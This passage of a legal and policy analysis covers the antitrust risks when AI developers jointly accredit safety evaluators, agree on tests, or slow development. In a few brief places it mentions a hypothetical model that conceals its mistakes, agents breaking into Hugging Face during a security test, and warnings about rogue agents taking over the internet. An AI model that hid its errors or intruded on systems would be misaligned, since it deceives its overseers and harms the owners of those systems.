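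One argument for it was that there were too few evaluators. The paper lists only six publicly known third-party evaluators of such risks as of September 2023. The authors could not find out which developers or governments four of them worked with. Only the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, was known to work with developers, namely Anthropic and OpenAI. The authors also thought that evaluators working with the leading developers focused on the most extreme dangers and neglected others, such as harm to political or economic systems.

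Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that a field may lack variety because of barriers to entry, the advantages of established firms, cronyism or monopolistic behavior. In that case, new evaluators will not appear unless someone changes the system through funding, independent oversight or competition policy. An evaluator without clients is therefore not necessarily a bad one, though in 2023 the field may have been too new to have many firms.

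They also argued that without a central body, each developer, evaluator and regulator has to deal separately with many others. In an invented example, 6 developers, 10 evaluators and 4 regulators make 124 possible pairs across the three groups. If they all dealt with one consortium instead, there would be 20 relationships to maintain. Evaluators would be less likely to duplicate one another's work, and developers would find it harder to shop among them for a weaker test.

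The same feature could make exclusion far more harmful. An evaluator that can approach 6 developers can survive a refusal from one of them. If the consortium also decided who ran each evaluation and whom to accredit, as the proposal contemplated, a single refusal could end the evaluator's business. Such control would be close to the "exclusive access" that the Supreme Court mentioned when describing which boycotts deserve the per se rule. Admitting evaluators as members would not remove the danger, because existing members would gain from keeping new evaluators out, much as members of the Associated Press once gained from excluding competitors.

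Such an organization would therefore need stronger protections than any of the three groups has published. It would have to publish its entry criteria in advance, give refused applicants written reasons, and let them appeal to people who neither buy nor sell tests. It should also let developers hire evaluators it has not accredited.

The NIST consortium comes closest to the proposed membership. Its members include both developers and evaluators, some of them foreign organizations. But it is a US agency's project, and its published task groups do not assign evaluations to evaluators or accredit them. MLCommons's AILuminate shows that a mixed group can produce a working safety test, but it does not show that such a group could handle the secrets or the pressure involved in testing an unreleased model.

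### The three consortia compared

| | NIST AI Consortium | MLCommons | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who may apply** | Organizations that can contribute expertise, products, data or models; no individuals | Any organization or individual | Companies that develop and deploy frontier models and meet two further conditions |
| **Who decides** | NIST, after internal screening | MLCommons; its board must approve the free classes without a vote | The Forum, which defines "frontier model" |
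| **Cost** | No fee in the published notices; members contribute staff time, tools or data | Free to $90,000 a year, plus an equal initiation fee for paying members | Member companies fund the Forum |
| **Who votes** | The published rules provide for no votes | Companies with at least 10 employees, and academics | Member companies run it; evaluators have no vote |
| **Are evaluators inside?** | Yes, including METR, Apollo Research and Irregular | Yes; the AILuminate working group is also open to nonmembers | Only as advisers, outside experts or recipients of grants |
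| **Appeal after a refusal** | No internal appeal in the published rules; limited court review, or a new application | None on the membership pages | None in the founding announcement |

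## The Standards Authority for Frontier AI planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. One of its reported functions is to accredit outside auditors, so it might decide which evaluators are good enough for developers to hire. The NIST consortium, MLCommons and the Frontier Model Forum do not decide this. The companies planning the Authority are among the evaluators' most important customers, so an evaluator that it refuses to accredit could lose most of its work.

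### From Hassabis's essay to a private body

The plan grew out of *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay that Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis published in July 2026. He proposed that the United States create a body to test the most capable models before release. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organization that polices Wall Street under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission. He hoped the new body would be working before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

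Hassabis had already shown the plan to almost every major AI lab. He decided to publish it after Anthropic's Mythos model raised concerns about cyberattacks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman called the proposal "thoughtful". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a stronger government role. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that he favored a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, that would have the power from its first day to block a model's release.

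The government then dropped out of the plan. The White House had drafted an executive order to create a public-private body, but the order stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) attributes this to a lack of support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese-language account of the same events, attributes it to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Both explanations could be true. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it got further involved.

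Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already discussing an AI safety standards body when Amodei publicly called for coordinated testing and auditing on September 12, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work on September 15. On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to launch the body without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

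As of early December, the companies do not appear to have announced a launch, a chief executive or any rules. Most of what the public knows about the Authority therefore comes from unnamed people who described an unfinished plan to reporters in September.

### What the Authority would do

According to 李, the Authority would support third-party testing before release and write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. It would also specify how labs should carry out their existing safety promises, and set up a system for accrediting audit firms and individual auditors.

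The working group has not decided whether the Authority should run tests itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests frontier models, but some in the group doubt that it has the resources to test increasingly complex models. They want to supplement the center's tests, but nobody has settled how the two bodies would divide the work. If the Authority ran its own tests, it would compete with the evaluators it accredits.

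The reported plan leaves out or postpones much of what Hassabis proposed:

| | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | Plan as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Government oversight** | Federal | None |
| **Membership** | Any organization whose models reach the frontier would count as a "Frontier Lab" | Undecided |
| **Votes** | A board that includes independent technical experts and open-source representatives; no voting rules | No public details |
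| **Definition of a frontier model** | A model that reaches certain scores on benchmarks chosen and regularly updated by the body | The Authority would choose the benchmarks; no thresholds yet |
| **Enforcement** | Voluntary review up to 30 days before release; later, a model would have to pass before deployment in the US | No public details |
| **Outside auditors** | The body could encourage more of them to enter the field | The Authority would accredit them |

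The definition of a frontier model determines which developers bear the cost of testing, and probably also which evaluators need accreditation. An evaluator that tests only smaller models might never have to apply. Benchmarks make the definition fairly objective once the Authority has chosen them, but its choice could favor some companies. For example, a coding benchmark might cover a developer of programming tools and miss a developer whose model is better at biology.

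Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download, are not expected to be in the first round of assessments. 李 attributes this to the vague definition, and adds that the standards could cover them later if their models reach the threshold. Meta might then have to either follow rules it did not help write or explain to customers why it does not follow them.

The working group discussed Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, who both have experience of evaluation, as possible scientific advisers. Barnes founded and runs METR. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the Commerce Department's center. The group had not formally approached everyone on its list, so Barnes and Christiano might not be appointed.

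Barnes would bring knowledge that a committee of developers lacks. But METR competes with other evaluators, and one that was refused accreditation could claim, as Radiant Burners did, that a rival had influenced the decision. A refused evaluator that had criticized OpenAI could make a similar complaint about Christiano's seat at the OpenAI Foundation. The Authority could easily address both problems by keeping its advisers out of individual accreditation decisions.

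### Why the founders did not wait for the government

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote in September that the company would work on voluntary standards "with or without government support". He argued that AI had entered a new phase and that companies should consider what they could build immediately. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety* also quotes him as saying that such standards would complement, not replace, mandatory federal safeguards.

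李 mentions a security test in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code. This added to the pressure, as did Congress's slow progress before the November elections. Waiting for a law could have left new models without common rules for a year or more, which is a good reason to start early. It is a weaker reason to leave outsiders off the board, since the founders could invite them without a law.

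On September 29, President Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, according to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*. Each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent external auditor, and make a board committee responsible for the auditors' reports. The accord does not name the auditors or specify exactly what they must test. The signatories also promised to meet regularly to develop standards, so Meta and Nvidia have a place in those talks whether or not they join the Authority.

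On December 3, the White House said the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The developers will therefore probably choose their first auditors before the Authority can accredit anyone. This gives those auditors an advantage, because the Authority's members will have an incentive to write criteria that the firms they already use can pass.

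### Objections to the plan

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs rules but asked who writes them and whose interests they protect, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The founders could answer that Hassabis's proposal exempts any model below the frontier, which would spare most startups the cost. But the exemption would not give Cohere a say in the Authority's standard, and a large customer might still ask Cohere to meet it.

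Cohere does not seem to oppose common standards as such. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, it later joined OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and several governments in signing a declaration that commits them to common technical standards and some independent testing. Google and Meta did not sign.

People in the industry also worry that the Authority could become a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open models. Hassabis wanted labs to help fix serious vulnerabilities found after release. A company that runs its model on its own servers can do this fairly easily, but one that has let thousands of people download its model cannot recall the copies. Hassabis suggested a seat for open-source representatives, who could raise such problems before a rule is final. It is unclear whether the founders have kept that idea.

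Other critics object to self-regulation in general. Some compare it to asking the biggest banks to prevent a financial crisis, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC report republished by Formosa Deportiva. In October, about 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, argued that voluntary commitments are not enough and called for an international body (CNA, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*). In November, California's governor released recommendations that the state, not the companies, set baseline standards and require independent testing (Random Length News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026).

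After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the US nuclear industry founded its own institute to improve safety, because one company's failure had damaged them all. Defenders of self-regulation can cite this precedent, and Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* recommends something similar for AI. But nuclear plants already had a federal regulator at the time, so the precedent is good support for Lehane's idea of an industry body that complements the law, and much weaker support for an industry body that operates without such law.

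The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* defends the White House accord by arguing that a developer can choose its own auditor without a government license, and that the Federal Trade Commission may be able to punish companies that break their public promises. The Authority could weaken the first advantage. If all its members agreed to use only accredited auditors, developers would face a licensing system run by their competitors.

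Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was even more skeptical, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new body mainly to answer public concern. The founders could reply that the Authority would do more than the Forum by accrediting auditors and perhaps testing models. But the doubt is reasonable as long as nobody knows what would happen to a member that broke the rules.

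### A refused evaluator: the facts

Suppose the Authority opens in 2027 and its three founders hold all the votes. It recommends that they hire accredited evaluators but does not require them to. It has no written accreditation criteria and no appeals process.

A small testing company earns $10 million a year, $8 million of it from the Authority's three founders. On its own initiative, it tests the public version of one founder's model and publishes its finding that the model conceals its mistakes far more often than the founder had claimed. Four months later, the Authority's members vote to refuse the company accreditation and notify it in a one-sentence letter. Within six weeks, all three founders end their contracts with the company. It then sues them and the Authority under Section 1 of the Sherman Act.

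**Agreement.** The vote shows that the members jointly refused accreditation. But the company lost its income because the members canceled their contracts, so it also has to show that they agreed to cancel. Each member could say it had lost confidence in an evaluator that failed accreditation. If that is true, the cancellations are lawful, even though they came close together.

Developers can also act alike without coordinating, for example when a government restricts them all. According to CNA, the Trump administration made US labs stop giving the UK's AI Security Institute early access to their models in 2026, then lifted the restriction in October.

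The company therefore needs evidence like the email in which Symantec's Mark Kennedy announced that his firm would not deal with testers outside the AMTSO standard. Such an email from one developer would help, and replies from the other two promising to do the same would help much more. The company can normally demand these emails only after its complaint survives a motion to dismiss. Until then, it depends on public statements and employees who are willing to talk.

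Employees may be afraid to provide evidence of a boycott. OpenAI fired three people in autumn 2026, and two of them believed it was because of how they had communicated with third-party evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Public statements are safer to use as evidence. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reported that four consumers relied on such statements when they sued over an alleged agreement to slow down AI. However, executives are less likely to discuss a boycott in public than a slowdown.

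**Boycott.** If the company proves an agreement, it will ask the court to apply the per se rule. Its refused accreditation and lost customers resemble the refused seal of approval and gas supply in *Radiant Burners*, but a judge would probably choose the rule of reason because the founders mostly buy tests rather than sell them. The company's argument would be stronger if it also sold security-testing software, because OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo would make OpenAI its competitor.

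The Authority is very unlikely to qualify for the protection that the 2004 Act gives standards development organizations. The Act requires a balance of interests, which the Authority lacks because developers hold every vote.

**Market power.** Suppose that developers spend $100 million a year on outside safety tests of frontier models, and the three founders account for $75 million. They control 75 percent of the demand, and the testing company has few other buyers. The founders would argue that the market also includes ordinary security testing of business software. If that wider market is worth $1.5 billion, their $75 million is 5 percent of it.

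The company has the stronger argument if its staff and tools are useful only for frontier models. It should also point out that, unlike NSS Labs, it cannot buy a copy of an unreleased product.

The founders would justify accreditation by saying that it protects trade secrets and makes test results more reliable. Both are good reasons to accredit evaluators, but the founders also need a reason to refuse this company. They would have one if it had leaked confidential material or run its tests in an insecure environment. The critical report used only the public version of the model, so it did not breach anyone's confidence.

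The timing and the letter also count against the founders. If they have no better reason, a court could infer that they wished to harm competition, as Brennan noted in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers*. The company could add that the founders had a less drastic option, such as provisional accreditation with supervised testing at the developers' offices.

To recover damages, the company must prove antitrust injury, most likely by showing harm to the insurers and business customers who rely on published tests. If it wins, and the lost contracts would have brought $2 million in profit, the court triples that to $6 million.

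Its best evidence might come from other evaluators. If two of them softened or delayed critical reports after the refusal because they feared for their own accreditation, buyers would be getting worse information. Evidence from even one insurer that could no longer find a test it used to rely on would also help.

Many real evaluators would have trouble at this step because they are nonprofits. An evaluator that tests models for free and is funded by grants has no lost profits to triple, though it could still ask the court to order the members to stop the boycott. CNBC quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, who says the field still lacks a viable business model.

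The testing company has a respectable case on these facts, but it depends on whether the emails show that the founders decided together to cancel the contracts. Without such evidence, a judge could dismiss the suit before considering the market or the injury.

### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose the standard is binding because the founders have signed a rule that they will hire only accredited evaluators. The company then doesn't need a secret email to prove an agreement, since the rule itself is one. The founders also can no longer argue that accreditation is voluntary, which helped the defendants in *NSS Labs*. They might still win by showing that the rule was necessary for security. In Europe, the Commission might treat such a rule as a restriction by object.

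A state could also make accreditation binding by requiring developers to use evaluators accredited by the Authority. The limits of *Allied Tube* would then apply, and the company could probably recover only for business it lost for reasons other than that requirement.

**The criteria are in writing.** Suppose the standard is again voluntary, but the Authority published its criteria a year before the critical report. The criteria require every evaluator to pass an outside security inspection, which the company failed. The company would probably lose, particularly if evaluators that had praised the founders' models had to pass the same inspection. If the Authority had waived the inspection for one of them, the written rule would be evidence for the company.

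A written rule can also harm competition, even if the Authority applies it equally to everyone. Suppose the criteria prohibited evaluators from publishing any result without the developer's consent, even for a public model. That could suppress information that buyers want. The company could then challenge the rule itself, with the written criteria as evidence of an agreement and a clear explanation of how competition suffers.

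An appeals process would have a limited effect on the legal analysis. Since *Northwest Wholesale Stationers*, the lack of a hearing has not by itself made an exclusion unlawful, and holding a hearing does not excuse a boycott. But an appeal would produce evidence, because a panel of three independent people, like the one in GSMA's rules, would have to hear the Authority's reasons for refusing an evaluator and could find that the refusal was a mistake.

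The company should use the appeal whichever way the panel might rule. If the panel upheld the refusal for a good reason, the founders would have a much better defense. If it reversed the refusal and the founders still would not hire the company, they could no longer give its lack of accreditation as the reason.

**The evaluator has other customers.** Finally, suppose there is no appeal, but Meta, xAI and several governments hire the company within three months and replace $7 million of the $8 million it lost. This puts it closer to the position of Pacific, the stationery seller that was larger than the cooperative that expelled it. The founders' share of the market may still be 75 percent, but the company can no longer argue that they cut it off from something essential, and its damages are small.

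The company could also find work outside frontier testing. OpenAI says the Appia Foundation's planned criteria are meant to cover infrastructure and applications as well as models, so the company might check business applications under them if Appia and its customers accept it. That would keep its staff employed but would not restore its access to the three founders' unreleased models.

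## Whether AI developers need an antitrust exemption to agree on safety standards

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for coordinated testing and urged the industry to develop its most advanced models more slowly. He wanted the government to mediate talks among the labs, or at least to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). Three days later, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not need a waiver for their joint safety work, which had been under way for several weeks (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*).

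Both could be right, because they had different agreements in mind. Lehane's talks seem to have been about safety cooperation, not a joint slowdown, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*. An antitrust exemption for developers' agreements would take a remedy away from anyone those agreements harm, which could include an evaluator that the developers refuse to hire.

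### Sharing a warning, adopting a test and slowing down

Suppose a developer discovers that a criminal group is using thousands of fake accounts to get around its safeguards, and it sends its competitors the details. Each competitor then decides for itself whether to block the accounts. The legal risk is small because the companies haven't agreed on a price, a product or a supplier. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in a 2014 policy statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. According to a law firm's analysis on Mondaq, the statement covered technical material such as threat signatures and defensive measures, not prices, costs or strategic plans. The risk would rise if the developer also shared its next release date.

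Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts the exchange of cyber threat indicators and defensive measures from antitrust law. The act expires on December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends it, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The House has passed a defense bill that would extend it through 2035. Felstead thinks some research sharing among AI labs might already fit the act's wording, but would prefer that Congress say so explicitly.

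If the main developers agree to run the same cyber test and publish the scores, each will design its models with that score in mind. A smaller developer whose model does badly on the test may lose customers, and so may an evaluator that sells a different test. Courts usually apply the rule of reason to such agreements, as Judge Freeman did in *NSS Labs*, because buyers may gain from them. The antitrust risk increases sharply if the developers also agree to reject every other test.

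Legal uncertainty may already discourage some joint testing. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, but only those already public. Felstead suggests they may have feared regulators. They may simply not have wanted to show a competitor an unreleased product.

An agreement to slow down development is the riskiest because it directly limits what competitors produce, and courts often treat such agreements like price fixing. Felstead describes a scheme in which labs would tell one another when a model crossed a danger threshold and all stop developing that type of model until the risk was under control. He thinks this could be the most useful safety measure, but that a court could easily see it as an illegal restriction of output. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which MLCommons used to limit the damages it could owe, would not help because it excludes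 agreements that restrict output.

Any AI company can slow development alone, but the usual argument for doing it together is that a company that slows down alone loses customers to those that do not. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reported that leading AI labs signed a statement in July 2026 about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Antitrust law protects that competitive pressure, and an agreement to slow down would be useful only because it removed the pressure.

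Agreeing on a common test can delay releases if developers also agree on a score limit. Suppose they agree that nobody will release a model that scores above 20 percent on the cyber test. One developer has a model that scores 25 percent in March, and it needs until June to improve the safeguards. Its customers wait three months because of a promise it made to its competitors. If the developers had only promised to publish their scores, this one could have decided for itself whether to release the model in March.

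### National Society of Professional Engineers: why safety was no defense

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an argument similar to the obvious defense of a joint slowdown, which is that it might prevent a disaster. The society's code of ethics prohibited engineers from competing on price, so a client had to choose an engineer before negotiating the fee. When the Justice Department sued, the society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to cut corners, and that bad engineering can kill people.

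Justice Stevens, writing for the Court, did not decide whether the society was right about the danger, because he considered the question legally irrelevant. Under the rule of reason, a defendant cannot win by arguing that competition is a bad idea in its industry. Stevens thought that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act, and that an industry wanting special treatment should ask Congress.

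Amodei warns that rogue AI agents could take over the internet, which would be a much larger danger than a badly designed bridge. But if the developers cited that danger in court to defend an agreement to compete less, they would be making the same argument the engineers made.

The ruling makes a testing standard easier to defend, because Stevens accepted that professional rules can promote competition. Suppose an insurer can't tell which of two models is harder to misuse, so it rewards neither developer for better safeguards. If both developers publish comparable scores, the insurer can offer better terms to customers of the safer model, which gives the developers a reason to compete on safety. The legal argument for the standard is that it informs buyers, even though it also makes AI safer in this example.

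The Court took a similar argument seriously in *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999). A dentists' association had restricted advertising about price and quality, arguing that patients cannot easily check such claims. Five justices thought the restrictions might plausibly help competition and required a fuller analysis than the appeals court had done.

The argument about information is weaker when developers agree to withhold every model with a bad score, because buyers can no longer decide how much the score matters to them. It is also limited as a defense of accreditation. Developers might argue that accreditation should keep the number of evaluators small because too many are competing for work and the cheap ones offer easy tests. The engineers made a very similar argument about bidding. Telling buyers which evaluators meet a published security standard is easier to defend, since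 a buyer can still choose an evaluator that doesn't meet it.

Experts disagree on how far the ruling goes. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust specialists, thought the ruling arguably prevents courts from balancing lost competition against safety, and worried that allowing this would force them to consider many other social goals. Another thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation without an exemption. The two views are compatible for a testing standard, as long as its defenders can show it helps buyers choose.

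### The subscribers' lawsuit over the joint slowdown

On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (TechSpot, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers*, 2026). They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country.

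They allege that the companies largely reached their agreement on September 12, when Amodei published his essay and Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed it. They trace the coordination to the July statement about competitive pressure. They say the harm is that slower development makes a paid subscription worth less.

The plaintiffs accept that AI development should slow down for safety, but they object to the companies arranging this privately. They argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which is roughly the holding of *Professional Engineers*.

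The antitrust claim is weakest on whether the executives made an agreement. Four executives can publicly support the same idea without promising one another anything. Amodei's request for a waiver suggests that he thought any detailed coordination had yet to happen, and the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine protects the request itself. Altman's response is harder for the defense to explain because, according to Tom's Hardware, he wrote that OpenAI did not believe it had to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin. But he was referring to work on giving the public confidence in AI, which need not mean slowing down.

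The plaintiffs would also have to show that better models would have reached them sooner without the agreement. If they could, the damages might be large even though each subscriber lost little. Suppose a six-month delay makes a subscription worth $2 a month less to each of 10 million people. Together they lose $120 million, which the court would triple to $360 million. Developers therefore have good reason to want protection from private suits as well as from the government.

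SpaceXAI tried to leave the case and take its dispute to arbitration. The plaintiffs opposed this in late October (Koenig, 2026). The judge has since refused to separate SpaceXAI from the other defendants, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, November 16, 2026). No court appears to have decided whether the companies agreed to anything.

The case is about subscriptions, but evaluators have reason to follow it. If the judge holds that public endorsements plausibly show an agreement, an evaluator could rely on executives' similar public statements that they will hire only accredited firms. If the judge instead dismisses the complaint for lack of an agreement, evaluators will know that they need private messages as evidence.

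### Guidance the agencies withdrew and have not replaced

Companies could once consult guidelines on collaboration among competitors, which the Justice Department and the FTC published in 2000. The guidelines explained how the agencies analyzed joint projects and set out "safety zones" for those unlikely to harm competition. The main zone covered collaborations whose members together had no more than 20 percent of each affected market, so the leading AI developers would probably have been too large for it. The developers could still have learned from the guidelines which features of a joint project worried the agencies.

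The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 because the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements and did not reflect later developments in the law. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chair, voted against the withdrawal. In February 2026 the agencies opened an inquiry into new guidance. The comment period closed in May, and they had issued no replacement by July, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. They do not appear to have issued one since. In September the Justice Department was reportedly considering guidance on AI safety, and the Chamber's contributors were still asking for guidance in November.

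The attorneys general of 11 states, including California and New York, and the District of Columbia sent a joint comment to the inquiry. According to a second law-firm analysis on Mondaq, they support applying the rule of reason to collaborations with a real benefit to competition, but oppose exceptions for particular industries and fixed safe harbors for sharing information.

For evaluators, the most useful part of the comment concerns ancillary restraints, restrictions that courts tolerate because a lawful joint project needs them. The attorneys general want the agencies to make clear that a restriction qualifies only if it is subordinate to the project and reasonably necessary for it. For example, an agreement to use a common cyber test may be lawful, but developers can run that test without agreeing to boycott anyone who offers another. Under the states' approach, the boycott would need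 its own justification.

### What enforcers and critics think of an exemption

Ferguson told an audience in Washington in September that he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption. He thought AI companies were asking for barriers to entry, and he compared combining regulation with an exemption to digging a moat. His concern is plausible, because large developers can afford to comply with expensive rules more easily than new ones can, and an exemption could let the large developers write those rules together. Some lawmakers and smaller technology companies have similar doubts, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

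Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, was more welcoming. He suggested that existing law could accommodate coordination on safety, referred to the 2014 statement on cyber threats, and promised a meeting to anyone at a frontier lab who had a concern. It is unclear whether he would extend this to an agreement on the pace of development.

Two enforcers from the Biden administration also opposed an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Antitrust Division, said that legitimate collaboration on safety and security does not need one because antitrust law does not prohibit it. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, argued that existing laws address dangerous and unvetted products and contain no exemption for AI. Her argument suggests that if the law already punishes a company for selling a dangerous product, the company has a reason to be careful without consulting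 its competitors.

In the *Washington Monthly* article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". But they also offered a way to structure safety talks until the federal government shows more leadership.

Gail Slater, who led the Antitrust Division in 2025, supports a bill that would create an exemption. She said that information sharing among rivals can harm competition but that the bill is well crafted to minimize the problem, according to *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office.

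Lehane said there was ample precedent for competitors helping one another with safety, and gave airlines as an example. That is a good argument for sharing incident reports, and perhaps for common tests, but a poor one for a joint slowdown. Airlines that exchange information about a faulty part still compete for passengers, but they would get into serious legal trouble if they agreed to fly fewer planes.

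Developers therefore probably do not need an exemption to warn one another or to agree on a test, but they probably do need one to agree to slow development, unless the government orders the slowdown.

### What the Banks–Schiff bill would exempt

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced their bill in July, several weeks before Amodei's essay. They presented it mainly as a defense against China. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Schiff's office, describes "distillation" attacks, in which foreign labs send millions of queries to an American model and use the answers to train a cheaper competitor.

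The text of the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) is much broader. It covers foreign theft of AI, help with biological or cyber weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, loss of human oversight, dangerous self-improvement by AI, and unauthorized access. For these risks it would create two exemptions:

- Companies could exchange information or assistance, including staff and software, in good faith and exclusively for a security purpose.
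- Companies could agree to delay or limit the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing or evaluation of AI, exclusively to reduce one of the risks. They would first have to notify the Justice Department of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction.

The department would not have to approve the restriction, and the bill sets no waiting period. The public could not obtain the notice through a freedom-of-information request.

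The second exemption would make something like Felstead's joint pause lawful, but neither exemption fits a common test very well. Google said in its endorsement that the bill would help companies collaborate on "much-needed standards and benchmarks", but the bill's text mentions neither. Developers could exchange test methods as information, and an agreement to withhold models that fail a test would count as a limit on release. But if developers merely agreed to run the same test, they might still have to rely on the rule of reason.

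The senators' summaries make the bill sound safer for outsiders than it is. Banks's office says the bill explicitly prohibits boycotts, but the clause that mentions boycotts, price fixing and market allocation applies only to the exemption for sharing information. Schiff's office says the second exemption covers the deployment of high-risk models, but doesn't mention that it also covers testing and evaluation.

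The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026). Asianet Newsable relayed a later Bloomberg report, which cited one unnamed person, that lawmakers had added it to the annual defense bill. Gold (2026) wrote in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in that bill earlier in the year, but the article's headline, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, describes only an attempt. The Senate's version of the defense bill had stalled in July, when a vote to begin debate failed. It is unclear whether the final version will include the exemption.

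### What each route protects against

Developers have several alternatives to the bill, which differ mostly in whom they prevent from suing. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law gives developers more room to coordinate than the debate suggests.

In a business review letter, the Justice Department states whether it currently intends to challenge a specific plan. The companies have to describe the plan in detail, and the department can change its mind, as it warned GSMA in the letter about eSIMs. A business review letter does not bind the FTC, the states or private plaintiffs. Several of the Chamber's contributors liked this option, and one asked for prompt responses.

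General guidance would help more companies, but it would be less specific. A judge in a private suit might find it persuasive but would not have to follow it. The agencies can also withdraw such guidance, as they did in 2024.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives stronger protection, but the president has to start the process. Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight* explains that the attorney general must find that an agreement is necessary for national defense and that no less restrictive alternative would reasonably achieve the same goal. The government must ordinarily publish the agreement. President Trump has used this route in his second term for munitions and nuclear energy. No published court decision has clarified how far the protection extends.

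The table shows how each route would affect the refused testing company in the Standards Authority example. The company lost contracts that would have earned it $2 million in profit, and it would normally recover $6 million if it won.

| Route | Suits by the government | Private suits | What the testing company could recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Business review letter** | The Justice Department does not currently intend to sue; the FTC and states still can | No protection | $6 million |
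| **Agency guidance** | Indicates when the two agencies are likely to sue | No protection, but it may persuade a judge | $6 million |
| **Notification under the cooperative research act** | Still possible, under the rule of reason | Limits damages to the actual loss | $2 million plus interest and costs |
| **Defense Production Act agreement** | A defense for conduct that follows the agreement | The same defense | Nothing if the defense succeeds |
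| **Banks–Schiff exemption** | A defense, though the attorney general may still obtain an injunction in some cases | A defense if the developers prove their purpose | Nothing if the defense succeeds; otherwise $6 million |

None of these routes would protect a developer from the European Commission, which could still apply Article 101 to an agreement that affects competition in the EU. The EU's antitrust chief does not seem eager to relax the rules for AI, judging by the Law360 headline *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

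### How an excluded evaluator could lose its remedy

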